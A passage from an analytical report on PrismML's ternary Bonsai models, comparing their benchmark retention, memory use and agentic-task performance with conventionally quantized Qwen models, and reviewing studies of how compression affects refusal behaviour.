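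Malik and colleagues infer that the knowledge is mostly gone. But the probe may have only detected the answer that the model was about to give, because its score for the original is almost the same as the original's own test score, 44.7%. Its failure on Cloe would then mean that Cloe had not worked out the answer by the final layer. Either missing facts or a failure to understand the question could cause that.

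The study is also a poor guide to how well procedures survive conversion. The original scored only 4% on GSM8K and Cloe 2%, which is too low to conclude much from. Cloe was also badly damaged in general, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 3.1 times the original's. When the same researchers later converted Qwen3-8B by calibration, perplexity on such text rose by only about a third. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might have restored some of what Cloe lost, and they trained it only once.

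However, further training on film reviews raised Cloe's score on SST-2 from 61.9% to 89.8%, which is 95.6% of the original model's score after the same training. A ternary model with poor general scores may therefore still be useful for a narrow task if a developer can train it for that purpose.

The conversion of Qwen3-8B is closer to Ternary Bonsai, and its results by task fit the factual explanation better. Malik and colleagues found that the converted model kept about 90% of its margin over guessing on BoolQ, where the model answers yes-or-no questions from a passage, and 91% of its score on LAMBADA, where it completes a passage. It kept 71% of its margin on MMLU and 60% on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

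But scores on MMLU's mathematics questions, which depend more on calculation than on recall, held up no better than the rest. Elementary mathematics fell from 70.1% to 54.2% and college mathematics from 59% to 38%, leaving 65% and 38% of the original margin over guessing. The model probably had to choose an answer without writing out its steps, which may be why its scores fell so much more than on PrismML's GSM8K test.

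PrismML's conversion may also be better. Ternary Bonsai 8B keeps 82% of Qwen3's margin over guessing on MMLU-Redux, while Malik and colleagues' version keeps 71% on MMLU. The two tests share most of their content but are scored differently, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

Scores on code and arithmetic can also drop sharply. In *Ternix*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) converted the newer Qwen3.5-9B to ternary weights by distillation on about 655 million tokens. Their model kept 84% of the original's score on MMLU, 60% on MMLU-Pro (a harder test with more answer options), 79% on GSM8K and 73% on HumanEval+. Ternary Bonsai 8B kept 98% on GSM8K and 94% on HumanEval+, so ternary models can retain these skills but don't always do so. One possible explanation is that PrismML's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

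Xu and colleagues also tested their model on a Chinese translation of MMLU-Pro, where it kept 62%, about the same as in English. A fifth of their training text was general-knowledge material in Chinese. Qwen3 handles many languages, but PrismML's benchmarks are essentially in English, so they don't measure how much ability was lost in the others.

Research on less extreme compression gives mixed evidence on whether recall suffers more than other abilities. *Bits and Memories* (2026) describes a model with 410 million parameters that lost nearly three quarters of its memorized passages at 4 bits, but less than half of its general ability, judged by perplexity. The average stretch it could reproduce correctly fell from about 28 tokens out of 32 to 12. Reciting a passage word for word is more fragile than knowing a fact, though, because a single wrong token breaks it. By contrast, *Task-Stratified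 Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning was nearly 40% more sensitive to the number of bits than recall, perhaps because small errors build up over a long chain of steps.

Factual knowledge thus seems to be one of several things the models lost. MMLU-Redux scores fall sharply at every model size, so it is safer to check factual answers from these models or put the relevant text in the prompt. The good GSM8K scores of the 8B and 4B models show that they can still do step-by-step arithmetic, but they may have lost other kinds of reasoning.

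### What users report

In online discussions, users of the Bonsai models have described them as good at short conversation but have complained of invented facts, calls to nonexistent library functions, and mistakes in simple logic. These anecdotes aren't a measure of how often the faults occur, and people are more likely to post a striking failure than an ordinary correct answer.

The complaints about facts are consistent with the MMLU-Redux scores. The invented functions are less surprising than the HumanEval+ score might suggest, because that benchmark consists mostly of short, self-contained problems in basic Python, which a model can solve without knowing many libraries. The names of library functions are also facts, and a model that recalls one imperfectly may produce a plausible substitute.

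These problems may not come from compression, since 16-bit models with 8 billion parameters also invent facts and functions. Some behaviour almost certainly comes from Qwen3 itself. For example, users have noticed that Bonsai refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Chinese companies commonly train their models to avoid this subject, and rounding the weights is unlikely to produce such a specific refusal.

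A user could separate the two causes by asking Bonsai and the 16-bit Qwen3 model of the same size the same questions several times, with the same settings. Faults that appear equally often in both models come from Qwen3, and any extra faults in Bonsai come from the conversion.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Alibaba trained Qwen3 to refuse harmful requests, and conversion could make it refuse them less or more often. None of PrismML's six benchmarks measures this. PrismML's announcement and download pages report no safety tests, and its *Technical references* doesn't mention any in its description of the ternary models' white paper.

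Studies of other low-bit models give reasons for concern. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five language experts rate replies to 1,067 difficult questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 7.4% of the questions at 16 bits and 7.8% with a 4-bit method called QUIK. With QUIP#, a 2-bit method, 13.5% of replies were unsafe, and gibberish or repetitive replies rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. Results also differed between methods with the same number of bits. In automatic ratings, the share of safe replies fell by 4 percentage points with AQLM, another 2-bit method, and by about 9 with QUIP#.

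Retraining a model during conversion may also make it less safe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested four compression methods on two chat models, and all four weakened safety. One was a form of quantization-aware training. After this training on harmless conversations, the 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the original. The 8-bit version complied with 15.1%, although rounding to 8 bits changes the weights very little, so most of the damage probably came from the retraining and not the loss of precision. PrismML most likely retrained its models too, so Ternary Bonsai may carry the same risk.

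Good benchmark scores don't rule out such a change. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while measured text quality stayed about the same or improved. The largest falls were in 4-bit versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Refusals fell by 12 points in a 2-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B, which was also among the nine. AI models judged the refusals. The quality measures mostly compared the wording and meaning of texts, so they differ from PrismML's benchmarks.

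Compression can also make a model more cautious. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested 4-bit versions of three small models. Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) 10 percentage points less often than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5 3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that the tester had begun. A later version of Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test. Kaya traced the changes to the particular pattern of rounding errors and concluded that each compressed version should be compared with the original separately.

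None of these studies tested a ternary model. The Qwen3 4B result is mildly reassuring, but it may not hold for Bonsai, because ternary rounding changes the weights far more than 4-bit rounding does. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by giving Qwen3 and Ternary Bonsai a standard set of harmful requests, to check for weaker refusals, and a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, to check for excessive ones.

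The result would matter most to developers who build the models into apps, since they may assume that the models refuse the same requests as Qwen3, and the users of their apps haven't chosen the model. A person who downloads the weights and wants harmful answers can remove the safety training even if the conversion preserved it.

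## Quality per gigabyte, and the comparison with other compressed models

Ternary Bonsai 8B scores far higher on benchmarks per gigabyte than 16-bit Qwen3 8B, but its lead over the compressed models people actually run on phones and laptops is much smaller. At about 1 GB, the ternary models are clearly ahead on short tasks. At 2.5 GB, a 4-bit Qwen3 4B competes strongly with them. Above 3 GB, a conventionally compressed Qwen3 8B is usually the better choice.

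### Intelligence density

PrismML measures quality per gigabyte with a figure it calls intelligence density:

density = −ln(1 − score/100) / size in GB

The score is the benchmark average, so the error rate is 1 − score/100. Ternary Bonsai 8B averages 75.5, so its error rate is 0.245. The negative natural logarithm of 0.245 is 1.41, and dividing that by 2.18 GB gives 0.645.

| Model | Average score | −ln(error rate) | Size | Density |
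|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 16-bit | 79.3 | 1.58 | 16.38 GB | 0.096 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B, GGUF file | 75.5 | 1.41 | 2.18 GB | 0.645 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B, ideal size | 75.5 | 1.41 | 1.75 GB | 0.80 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 70.5 | 1.22 | 1.15 GB | 1.06 |
| Ternary Bonsai 4B, GGUF file | 70.7 | 1.23 | 1.07 GB | 1.15 |
| Ternary Bonsai 1.7B, GGUF file | 58.5 | 0.88 | 0.46 GB | 1.91 |

Such a measure is reasonable because memory is the hard limit on a phone, and a ranking by score alone doesn't help someone choose a model for one. The logarithm also makes sense, because each halving of the error rate adds the same amount, 0.69, whether the score rises from 50 to 75 or from 90 to 95. The last errors are usually the hardest to remove, and a user who corrects a model's mistakes has half as much to do at 95% as at 90%. A plain ratio of score to size would rate those two models nearly equal if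 they were the same size.

The problem is that size affects density much more than quality does. If a file doubles in size, the logarithm must also double to keep the density the same, which means the error rate must be squared. A 2.18 GB model would have to score 90 to match the density of the 1-bit model. That is 11 points more than the score of the 16-bit Qwen3 8B, which both the 1-bit and ternary models come from. The 16-bit model would have to score 99.997 to match the ternary model's density.

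The measure therefore favours small files almost regardless of how good they are. It ranks the 1-bit 8B model above the higher-scoring ternary 8B model, and the three ternary models in reverse order of their scores. A model that scored 30% in 0.25 GB would reach 1.43 and beat every 8B model in the table. A one-megabyte program that scored 10% overall by guessing on the multiple-choice questions would reach 105.

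Counting only the weights exaggerates the effect. The KV cache is the same size for the 1-bit and ternary 8B models. With a cache for 32,768 tokens, the ternary model takes 7.0 GB and the 1-bit model 6.0 GB. Both then have a density of 0.20, so the 1-bit model loses its large lead.

Densities from different PrismML releases aren't comparable either. For its 27B models, PrismML switched to a base-2 logarithm, which makes every figure 44% higher, and used the ideal file size instead of the size users download. PrismML reports a density of 0.400 for the ternary 27B model, but the formula and kind of file size used on the April download page would give 0.23.

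Comparing the scores of models that fit in a fixed amount of memory is more useful. It also avoids having to decide how many points a gigabyte is worth.

### The missing 4-bit competitors

The main criticism of the April launch is that PrismML compared Ternary Bonsai only with 16-bit models. The competitors in PrismML's 8B table take up 14.6 to 16.6 GB, while the 4-bit versions that most people run at home are less than a third of that size.

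The closest competitor is probably Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from the same family, which averages 77.1 on PrismML's benchmarks at 16 bits. The company Unsloth publishes a version in Q4_K_M, llama.cpp's most common 4-bit format. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) lists that file at 2.50 GB, which makes it 15% larger than the ternary 8B file.

This comparison is hypothetical because it estimates the average of a 4-bit Qwen3 4B on PrismML's benchmarks. If the model lost nothing at 4 bits, its density would be 0.59. If it lost two points, its average would be 75.1 and its density 0.56. Ternary Bonsai 8B has an average of 75.5 and a density of 0.645. Its density is 9% to 16% higher than these estimates, and almost seven times that of the 16-bit Qwen3 8B. Ternary Bonsai 8B and the 4-bit Qwen3 4B would be about equally good overall.

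Qwen3 4B and the ternary 8B model would have different strengths. At 16 bits, Qwen3 4B leads by 7.2 points on MMLU-Redux and by 5.0 on BFCL, which tests function calling. The ternary model leads by 3.0 points on HumanEval+ and 1.8 on IFEval, but those two margins could be due to chance. Qwen3 4B would also process a prompt almost twice as fast.

Writing speed would probably be similar because the files are similar in size. The speed advantage of ternary weights is clearest when both versions have the same number of parameters. Wang and colleagues timed Qwen3-4B on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card at 226 tokens per second in Q4_K_M and 320 in a ternary format, a gain of 42%. On an Intel desktop processor, a more tightly packed ternary file raised the speed from 19 to 37 tokens per second.

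At about 1 GB, the same reasoning favours PrismML. Qwen3 1.7B takes 1.11 GB in Q4_K_M, almost the same as the ternary 4B model's 1.07 GB. Even at 16 bits, Qwen3 1.7B averages 66.6, against 70.7 for the ternary model, so a 4-bit version is unlikely to match it. The ternary model scores higher on four of the six benchmarks, including by 21 points on HumanEval+, and lower on MuSR and BFCL.

PrismML's 1-bit 8B model is about the same size as the ternary 4B model, at 1.15 GB, and has practically the same average score, 70.5. The ternary model does better on facts, mathematics and code, and the 1-bit model is better at following instructions. Halving the number of parameters therefore lowered the average about as much as reducing the possible values of each weight from three to two.

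### Measured scores at 2, 3 and 4 bits

How much Qwen3 loses under ordinary compression depends heavily on the method. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several older methods shortly after Alibaba released the models. Its MMLU scores include those for GPTQ, the calibration method that corrects later weights for earlier errors, and AWQ, which rescales the most important weights before rounding. Both used groups of 128 weights.

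| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit, GPTQ | 4-bit, AWQ | 3-bit, AWQ | 2-bit, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 33.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.7 | 67.6 | 64.1 | 31.5 | 24.4 |

The 2-bit models scored no better than guessing. At 4 bits, GPTQ lowered Qwen3 4B's score by only 2.1 points, so the two-point loss assumed above is plausible.

The 3-bit results are less reliable. The 3-bit 8B model scored higher without the small groups (52.2) than with them (33.2), although smaller groups should reduce rounding errors. One row for the 4B model also repeats the figures for the 1.7B model, apparently by mistake. The study provides stronger evidence that 4 bits work well and that simple 2-bit methods fail.

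The "2-bit" files people download do better than the last column suggests because they keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Unsloth's Q2_K version of Qwen3 8B averages 3.21 bits per weight, and even Unsloth's smallest version, IQ2_XXS, averages 2.54.

Sukthanker and Cameron, who work at Microsoft, ran the same tests on these files and the Bonsai models. They first expanded every file to 16-bit numbers, so the scores reflect the weights and not the software that normally runs them. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, each model wrote out its reasoning and had four attempts per problem. A correct answer counted only if the model finished its reasoning within about 32,000 tokens. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, each model had 16 attempts per problem.

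| Qwen3 8B version | Size | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.4 GB | 73.0 | 87.9 | 63.4 | 96.9 | 71.2 |
| Q2_K | 3.28 GB | 67.4 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.61 GB | 59.2 | 47.4 | 24.4 | 35.2 | 1.0 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 2.18 GB | 64.4 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 83.7 | 24.4 |
| ThinkBit | 2.08 GB | 64.8 | 84.5 | 47.0 | 92.2 | 46.9 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.16 GB | 57.8 | 77.8 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 12.6 |

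These results support PrismML's account of how much the 8B model lost on general knowledge. On MMLU, the ternary model kept 82% of the original's margin over guessing, the same share as in PrismML's test on MMLU-Redux. On GSM8K, it kept 94% of the original's score, slightly less than the 98% PrismML found.

Ternary Bonsai is also far better than IQ2_XXS, even though IQ2_XXS is 20% larger. Q2_K, which is 50% larger than the ternary model, is a much stronger competitor. It matches the ternary model on GSM8K and beats it by 3 points on MMLU, 7 on MATH-500 and 21 on AIME. The ternary model is ahead only on HumanEval, by nine tasks out of 164.

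ThinkBit is Sukthanker and Cameron's own conversion method. It mixes ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit layers according to how sensitive each layer is, and its final training stage includes complete worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The comparison with Bonsai somewhat favours ThinkBit because its developers used mathematics problems to choose between versions of their model. This does not affect the gap between Ternary Bonsai and Q2_K.

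The experiments also suggest that Ternary Bonsai struggles with long mathematics partly because of its training data. Before training on complete solutions, ThinkBit 8B scored 86.6 on MATH-500 and 28.8 on AIME, not far above Ternary Bonsai. That training raised its scores to 92.2 and 46.9 without changing the file size. PrismML might therefore be able to recover much of the loss with different training data. But ThinkBit isn't purely ternary, so a fully ternary model might not do as well.

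For now, ThinkBit isn't a practical alternative on a phone. Its developers plan to release the code once a venue accepts the paper, and current software stores the model's weights in 4-bit slots. As a result, the 8B model's weights take up about 6.1 GB of memory when it runs, even though its compressed data is 2.08 GB.

PrismML's model looks strong among purely ternary conversions of Qwen3 8B. *RoleQ* (2026) reports an MMLU score of 52.9 for the published CAT-Q version, which uses 1.71 bits per weight. Ternary Bonsai scored 64.4 in a different test set-up, but the difference in set-up is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 11 points. The gap is further evidence that PrismML did more than calibrate the model.

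Among the smaller files, the best choice depends heavily on the task. The first column of scores averages seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The BFCL scores cover only part of that benchmark.

| File | Size | Seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BFCL, part | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Q4_K_M | 1.11 GB | 58.7 | 55.7 | 66.0 | 33.5 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
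| Qwen3 1.7B, Q3_K_M | 0.94 GB | 55.7 | 53.1 | 60.9 | 26.2 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Q2_K | 0.78 GB | 49.2 | 40.0 | 31.8 | 18.3 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | 0.46 GB | 55.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 74.7 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Q4_K_M | 0.40 GB | 46.5 | 35.0 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 70.4 | 69.2 |

The ternary 1.7B model beats the Q2_K version of the same model on every test, and its file is 40% smaller. On the seven-test average and GSM8K, it also comes close to the 3-bit version, which is twice its size. On HumanEval it beats the 16-bit original's score of 41.5. The difference of 11 tasks may be partly chance, or another sign that PrismML's training text was rich in code.

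The ranking is very different on long mathematics. Qwen3 0.6B at 4 bits has about a third as many parameters as the ternary 1.7B model and a slightly smaller file, yet it scores 23 points higher on MATH-500. The 4-bit Qwen3 1.7B scores 90.8 on the same test, while Ternary Bonsai 8B, whose file is about twice as large, scores 83.7. The ternary 8B model is still much better than the 4-bit 1.7B model at short answers, leading by 9 points on MMLU, 17 on GSM8K and 29 on HumanEval.

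### PrismML's comparison with a 2-bit version of Qwen3.6

In July 2026, PrismML partly answered the criticism by including compressed competitors in its tests of Ternary Bonsai 27B. These are the average scores it reported over 15 benchmarks for versions of Qwen3.6-27B, with the models writing out their reasoning.

| Version | Bits per weight | Size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 54 GB | 85.07 |
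| 4-bit (Q4_K_XL) | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 84.99 |
| 2-bit (IQ2_XXS) | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.73 |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 2.125 | 7.2 GB | 80.49 |

The ternary model scores almost 8 points higher than the 2-bit version, and the file that users download is about three quarters of the size. PrismML's figure of less than two thirds is based on the ideal size of 5.9 GB. Using the download size instead reduces the ternary model's advantage in intelligence density from 2 times to 1.6 times.

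The 2-bit version's average score doesn't show where it fails. It scored 88.93 on MMLU-Redux, slightly above the ternary model's 88.05. But on the 2026 AIME problems it scored only 57.5 to the ternary model's 87.5, and on LiveCodeBench, a test of harder programming, 56.4 to 82.8. PrismML points out that someone who tries the 2-bit version casually could easily miss the damage, since short factual questions hardly reveal it. The same is true of the April ternary models, whose losses on long mathematics don't appear in PrismML's launch benchmarks.

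The comparison would be more convincing with more competitors. PrismML describes the 2-bit version as the most aggressive conventional one, and it tested no version of Qwen3.6-27B between 9.4 and 17.6 GB. Sukthanker and Cameron's results suggest that quality can rise steeply in that gap. For Qwen3 14B, moving from IQ2_XXS to Q2_K made the file 29% larger and raised the AIME score from 26.7 to 63.0. But a somewhat larger 2-bit file doesn't guarantee a good result. PrismML also tested an 11.8 GB 2-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 31B, which averaged only 73.3, down from 84.6 at 16 bits.

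PrismML's figures also show that a good 4-bit version scored within a tenth of a point of the 16-bit model, while the ternary model made 30% more errors. Anyone with enough memory for either gets better answers from the 4-bit version.

### Newer small models

Someone choosing a model in late 2026 can also consider Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which is newer than Qwen3. ArmanJR, a user who independently tested the April models against Qwen3.5, found Ternary Bonsai 8B level with Qwen3.5-4B. The ternary 4B model came within two points of Qwen3.5-4B at 40% of its size, and the ternary 1.7B model scored 12 points higher than Qwen3.5-0.8B.

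If ArmanJR used the 1.07 GB file for the ternary 4B model, Qwen3.5-4B must have taken about 2.7 GB, which is typical of a 4-bit version. In that case, Ternary Bonsai 8B needs about a fifth less memory than Qwen3.5-4B for the same quality. This is a modest saving for a model with twice as many parameters, and it suggests that one generation of progress in training small models improved quality per gigabyte nearly as much as ternary compression did.

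The 4B result is more favorable to PrismML, because using 60% less memory for a loss of two points would be a good trade on almost any phone. But the result needs confirmation. Unless a test has several thousand questions, chance alone can easily produce a two-point gap or obscure a larger one. A different selection of tasks could also change the ranking, as the contrasting results on GSM8K and MATH-500 show.

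The comparison is also between an older base model and a newer one. A fairer test of the ternary format would use base models from the same generation, such as Qwen3.5-4B at 4 bits and a ternary model made from Qwen3.5-9B.

### Which model suits which memory budget

The table gives the best choice among the April Bonsai models and conventional versions of Qwen3 for each amount of memory available for the weights. The choices for long reasoning at 2.5 GB and in the ternary 4B's size class are partly inferred, because Sukthanker and Cameron's main results don't include scores for any 4B model.

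| Memory for weights | Short answers, code and simple mathematics | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB | Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | Qwen3 0.6B, 4-bit |
| 1.1 to 1.2 GB | Ternary Bonsai 4B | Qwen3 1.7B, 4-bit |
| 2.2 GB | Ternary Bonsai 8B | Qwen3 1.7B, 4-bit |
| 2.5 GB | Ternary Bonsai 8B or Qwen3 4B, 4-bit | Qwen3 4B, 4-bit |
| 3.3 GB | Qwen3 8B, Q2_K, or Ternary Bonsai 8B for code | Qwen3 8B, Q2_K, or Qwen3 4B, 4-bit |
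| 4.1 GB and above | Qwen3 8B, 3-bit or 4-bit | Qwen3 8B, 3-bit or 4-bit |

The case for the ternary models is strongest at around 1 GB. A 4-bit file of that size has room for fewer than 2 billion parameters, and models that small store noticeably fewer facts and are noticeably less capable. At larger file sizes, a conventionally compressed model can already be good, so a ternary model's extra parameters matter less. Qwen3 4B, at 2.5 GB, is the safer choice for factual questions and function calls, and Qwen3.5-4B, at 2.7 GB, is too if ArmanJR's result holds up.

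The KV cache also needs memory, which can shift the choice back towards smaller files. Within an iPhone app's memory limit of about 6 GB, Qwen3 4B at 4 bits leaves room for about 24,000 tokens, nearly as many as Ternary Bonsai 8B. The 3-bit version of Qwen3 8B takes 4.12 GB and leaves room for fewer than 13,000. Difficult problems can take tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the 3-bit model may run out of memory on the tasks where it would otherwise do better.

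## Whether the approach holds on larger models and longer tasks

When PrismML released the April models, users asked whether the approach would work on bigger ones. PrismML has since converted two models with 27 billion parameters, and the ternary versions keep about 95% to 98% of the originals' average benchmark scores. September's Bonsai 2 27B did much worse on long tasks, losing much of the original model's ability to work as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools and responding to the results. A new version in November restored most of that ability.

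### Retention at 27 billion parameters

The scores in this table are PrismML's own. Cornelißen reports the November ones from the model's download page.

| Model | Released (2026) | Base model | Size | Average, original → ternary | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 14 July | Qwen3.6 27B | 5.9 GB ideal, 7.2 GB file | 85.1 → 80.5 (15 tests) | 94.6% |
| Ternary Bonsai 2 27B | 17 September | Qwen3.8 27B | 5.9 GB | 85.4 → 83.9 (20 tests) | 98.2% |
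| Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B | 24 November | Qwen3.8 27B | 5.9 GB | 84.3 → 82.1 (16 tests) | 97.4% |

Each release used a different set of tests, so these percentages don't show whether larger models lose less. The July set, which PrismML lists test by test, includes all six April benchmarks. The next table uses only those six.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 27B (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.6 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 87.1 |
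| Ternary | 58.5 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| Points lost | 8.1 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Retention | 88% | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Increase in errors | 24% | 28% | 18% | 25% |

The approach works at 27 billion parameters, but increasing size beyond 8 billion seems to help only slightly. The 27B model loses slightly fewer points than the 8B model, but its errors increase by a larger proportion. PrismML also ran the 27B model in reasoning mode, which may have offset some of the loss.

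Factual knowledge held up better than in April. The MMLU-Redux score fell 5.4 points, about half as much as for the 8B model. The largest losses were on MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images (79.9 to 69.0), IFBench, a harder test of following instructions (68.0 to 58.5), and τ²-Bench, in which the model handles customer-service requests over several turns (82.9 to 73.6). Ternary weights may not be the only cause of the loss on images, because PrismML compressed the image-processing part of the model separately, to 4 bits.

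PrismML advertised Bonsai 27B, released in July, as the first model of its class to run on a phone, but this claim applies only to the 1-bit version. That version takes 3.9 GB and keeps 89.5% of the original model's average score. The ternary version is too large for an iPhone app.

### What improved in September

PrismML built Bonsai 2 27B from a newer base model and also changed the conversion. PyTorchKR explains that the model now uses weights rotated in blocks of 1,024. Each rotated weight is the sum of all 1,024 original weights in its block, with some signs reversed, divided by 32. This spreads the effect of an unusually large weight across the block, so that weight no longer forces up the scale of its group.

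Retention rose from 94.6% to 98.2%, but the two figures come from different sets of tests. Although thirteen tests appear in both sets, they can't be compared one by one because PrismML's September announcement gives only an average for each category. The mathematics (four tests), instruction-following (two) and tool-use (two) categories contain the same tests in both releases. On those eight tests, retention rose from 95.3% to 99.5%, so an easier selection of tests doesn't explain the improvement.

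Part of Bonsai 2's higher score comes from its newer base model. In the September results that PrismML published, Qwen3.6 averages 86.0 on these eight tests, Qwen3.8 averages 88.8 and Bonsai 2 averages 88.3. If conversion kept the same share of the base model's score as in July, a ternary Qwen3.6 would score about 81.9 and a ternary Qwen3.8 would score 84.6. By this estimate, the newer base accounts for 2.7 of the 6.4 points gained, or about two fifths, and better conversion accounts for the rest.

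The split is approximate because PrismML seems to have changed its test settings. The same Qwen3.6 model scored 78.5 on the two instruction tests in July but 74.5 in September. The results also can't separate the effect of the rotation from that of any change in training.

On the full set of 20 tests, the ternary model comes close to a good 4-bit version. Cornelißen reports 98.7% retention for the 4-bit version, half a point higher than the ternary model, with a file three times as large.

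### The smaller models from October

On 15 October, PrismML added models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters to the Bonsai 2 family. They are based on Qwen3.5, while the April models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, were based on Qwen3. If the new models use 1.76 bits per weight, as Bonsai 2 27B does, they would take about 0.44, 0.88 and 1.98 GB, compared with 0.46, 1.07 and 2.18 GB for the April models' GGUF files.

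A higher score for one of the October models could come from the newer base, the better conversion or, for the 2B and 9B models, the extra parameters. The April results limit how much the conversion could contribute, because even a perfect conversion of Qwen3 would only have matched the original models' scores. On PrismML's six April benchmarks, that would have meant a gain of 3.8 points for the 8B model, 6.4 for the 4B and 8.1 for the 1.7B, so better conversion has more room to help the smallest model. If the 9B model scores 10 points higher than April's 8B on those benchmarks, at least 6 of the points must come from the base, the extra parameters or training that goes beyond imitating the original.

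The newer base doesn't guarantee a large gain on short questions either. In ArmanJR's test, April's ternary 4B model scored 83.0%, within two points of Qwen3.5-4B. A ternary version of Qwen3.5-4B would need to keep about 98% of the original's score to match the April model, which kept only 92% of its own original's score on PrismML's benchmarks. To measure the base's contribution fairly, someone would have to convert Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 the same way and run both ternary models through the same tests.

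### How a high average hid the damage

PrismML's September announcement described Bonsai 2 27B as practically "lossless" and said that it preserved much of the original's performance on long tasks. The November results that PrismML published for the same model are very different:

- **SWE-bench Verified**, in which the model fixes real problems in software projects: 60.8, against 80.6 for the original.
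- **Terminal-Bench 2.1**, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line: 52.8, against 70.8.
- **AppWorld**, in which the model carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps: 51.2, against 93.2.
- **DeepSWE**, a harder test of software engineering: 0, against 30.1.

The 98.2% retention figure excludes these four tests. Adding them to the other 20 would lower it to about 93%, and even that average would not show the zero. The September white paper includes results for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but PrismML left them out of the table in its announcement. PyTorchKR describes these results as far more conservative than the average suggests.

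The mix of tests in the average also makes losses harder to see. Four of the 20 tests are in mathematics, where the original averaged 97.1 and the ternary model 96.6. Nearly every good model solves these problems, so they can't reveal much damage. The ternary model also scored 1.4 points higher than the original on following instructions, which offset part of its losses on knowledge and images.

Even the programming scores did little to predict problems on longer tasks. On LiveCodeBench, where each problem stands alone, Bonsai 2 scored 83.8 to the original's 87.6. Repairing a real project takes many more decisions, because the model has to find the relevant files, edit them, run the tests and interpret the results, and each step depends on the ones before it.

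### Why small errors accumulate

Suppose that a task takes 50 steps and that one serious mistake at any step ruins it. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are unrelated, its chance of completing the task is

*p*^50.

If the model gets 99.57% of steps right, it completes 80.6% of its tasks, the same rate as Qwen3.8 on SWE-bench. If it gets 99.01% right, it completes 60.8%, the same rate as Bonsai 2. Going from one mistake in about 230 steps to one in 100 is therefore enough to produce the whole 20-point gap. A benchmark that tested single steps would show a difference of about half a percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for chance.

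Real agents can recover from a mistake if, for example, a failed test reveals it. But an uncorrected mistake stays in the text that the model reads before each later step, so it can lead to others. A model might misread an error message, change the wrong file and then spend the rest of the run trying to repair the problem that created. Compression can make the first mistake more likely and the model worse at noticing it.

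Accumulated slips probably don't explain Bonsai 2's zero on DeepSWE. The model keeps 75% of the original's SWE-bench score. If DeepSWE tasks took five times as many steps, the same calculation would leave it with 0.75^5, or about 24%, of the original's DeepSWE score, which is about 7. A score of zero suggests that the model also had a more specific fault. One candidate is its tendency to think too long and repeat itself in loops, which PrismML acknowledged in November. A loop can use up the whole time or token limit even if the earlier steps were correct.

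### What Bonsai 2.5 changed

Bonsai 2.5 has the same base, number format and size as Bonsai 2, but different training. PrismML worked on how the model interprets the results of tool calls, changes course after a failure and keeps to its objective. The company says the new version completes tasks with fewer turns and tokens.

The scores below come from PrismML's download page, as reproduced in Local Model Watch's *「Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF」27Bの3値化テキスト生成モデル* (2026). The last column shows scores for Unsloth's conventional 2-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B, which averages 2.27 bits per weight.

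| Test | Qwen3.8, 16-bit (53.8 GB) | Bonsai 2 (5.9 GB) | Bonsai 2.5 (5.9 GB) | Unsloth 2-bit (7.6 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 71.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 | 53.9 |
| DeepSWE | 30.1 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 17.7 |
| AppWorld | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 | 89.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 80.6 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| τ³-Bench | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 |
| BFCL v3 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
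| BFCL v4 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 67.2 | 66.2 |

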